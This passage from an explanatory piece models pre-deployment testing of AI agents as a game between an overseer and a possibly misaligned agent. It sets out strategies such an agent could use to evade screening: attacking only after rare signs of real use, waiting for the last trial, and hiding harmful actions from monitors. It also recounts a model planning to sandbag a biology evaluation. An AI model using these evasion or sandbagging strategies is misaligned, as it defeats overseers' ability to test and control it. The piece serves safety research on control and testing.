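It is far more damaging if the agent can recognise some real uses as real. If 1 percent of real uses carry a sign that never appears in tests, the agent's best plan against 999 tests is to attack only when it sees that sign. It then passes every test and attacks about 100 times in 10,000 real uses. More tests would neither detect nor prevent these attacks. With N tests, this plan is best once the sign appears in at least 1/(N + 1) of real uses, so a larger set of tests makes the agent willing to wait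 for a rarer sign.

An agent that dislikes harmless work cannot as easily wait for the sign before attacking, because it must attack often enough to make deployment worthwhile. If it loses as much from each harmless task as it gains from each attack, enough tests will still expose it unless the sign appears in at least half of real uses.

These results affect how to interpret reports that AI models notice tests. Under the assumptions used here, a model that often suspects it is being tested is less of a problem than one that can occasionally be certain it is not being tested.

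Kovařík and colleagues describe an early example in which Claude 3.7 recognised a test of its readiness for deployment. It had read that a high biology score would prevent its release and planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed that a model can also fail to act on a sign it is able to recognise.

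### When screening survives

In Proposition 3, Chen and colleagues show that an overseer with enough tests can still screen out a misaligned agent that sees signs of whether it is being tested, if every sign it might see also occurs in tests with at least some fixed probability. A sign can be rare in tests and common in real use, as long as it doesn't prove that the agent is in real use.

The misaligned agent in their model dislikes harmless work, so being deployed is worthwhile to it only if it attacks fairly often after at least one of the signs. As the overseer adds tests, that sign keeps appearing in them, and eventually the agent attacks in a test. Adding tests works even if the signs are correlated from one test to the next, but it does not work against an agent that is indifferent to harmless work. Such an agent passes more than a third of the time even when there are no signs.

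The number of tests needed can be large. Suppose the agent loses as much by doing harmless work as it gains from an attack, and it sees one of two signs each time. The first sign appears in 90 percent of tests, and the second appears in 90 percent of real uses. The agent always behaves after the first sign and attacks about two thirds of the time after the second. Its chance of passing 100 tests is then about 0.1 percent. If the first sign appears in 99 percent of tests, that chance rises to 37 percent, and the overseer needs about 1,000 tests to bring it back to 0.1 percent.

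Giving the agent more accurate information about real use can even help the overseer. Chen and colleagues describe a case where the misaligned agent gains more from an attack than it loses from harmless work. Making the second sign more reliable in real use makes deployment more valuable to this agent, so it tries harder to pass the tests and attacks less often when it sees that sign. Making the first sign more reliable in tests has the opposite effect.

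Resampling meets the condition in Proposition 3 automatically, because any sign of real use in the context at step 120 is present in all five draws, including the four that will not run. So even an agent that is certain it is doing real work doesn't know which draw will run.

### Agents that remember their tests

An agent whose notes persist between tasks could remember earlier tests, though not its other draws at the same step. An overseer bound to a random number of tests can still screen such an agent. By Proposition 4, it can also discipline the agent.

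To do this, the overseer makes longer series of tests more likely than shorter ones. In the earlier disciplining example, where the agent gains 4 from an attack and loses 1 by doing harmless work, each number of tests would be 1.25 times as likely as the one before. With at most 19 tests, the agent gains nothing by attacking before the twentieth trial. That trial is the real one in about 20 percent of deployments, so that is about how often the agent attacks, and it is close to the lowest rate the agent would accept.

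Under Proposition 5, the tests are worthless without commitment, because a misaligned agent can wait for the last possible trial. In the same example, suppose the agent is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a good action benefits the overseer as much as a bad one harms it. The overseer's average payoff is then zero without commitment, compared with nearly 0.8 with it.

The overseer's commitment to the rule is also less credible here than with a forgetful agent, because keeping it means deploying the agent at a moment when a misaligned one would certainly attack. With a forgetful agent, keeping it only means rejecting some agents that the overseer could have used profitably.

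An agent that places some value on harmless work is again the exception. The overseer can give every trial the same small chance of being the real one. If the agent values harmless work 1 percent as much as an attack and that chance is below 1 percent, the agent never attacks, and the overseer has no reason to break its rule.

### Will testing still work on far more capable systems?

Researchers disagree about whether tests will remain informative as models improve. One view, which Kovařík and colleagues describe but do not share, is that developers will always be able to make tests that look real, or will detect scheming by examining a model's internal activity. More capable AI could help build realistic tests. The opposite view is that a superintelligent system will notice enough clues to reliably tell tests from real use, so work on better tests creates a false sense of safety.

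Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence for the pessimistic view is far from conclusive. They expect the outcome to depend on whether making realistic tests or seeing through them becomes easier as AI improves, and nobody has measured this well. They are also cautious about examining a model's internals, because a model that knew about the examination might make it less informative, though this may be harder than faking behavior on an ordinary test. They disagree with people who would rather wait for clearer signs of scheming before working on the problem, because scheming might not be noticed when it first occurs and solutions could take time to develop.

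Pessimists can point out that, in the models above, 999 tests are useless against an agent that is indifferent to harmless work if just one real use in 1,000 carries a sure sign that it is real. This is especially worrying if one attack would be catastrophic. Optimists can answer that tests do not have to copy reality perfectly, as long as every sign of real use also appears in some of them. An overseer can arrange this by saving the contexts of real tasks and drawing from them again later.

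That answer is strongest for a single action. A saved context reproduces everything the agent saw before it acted, but if the replay continues past that action, the overseer has to simulate the results, and a more capable agent may spot the difference. The dispute is mainly about whether the agent can identify a test, but even a realistic test doesn't help if the overseer cannot recognise the attack. A far more capable agent could lower r by finding harmful actions that look harmless to any monitor or auditor. Adding draws and tests would then fail even if the agent could never tell which situations were real.
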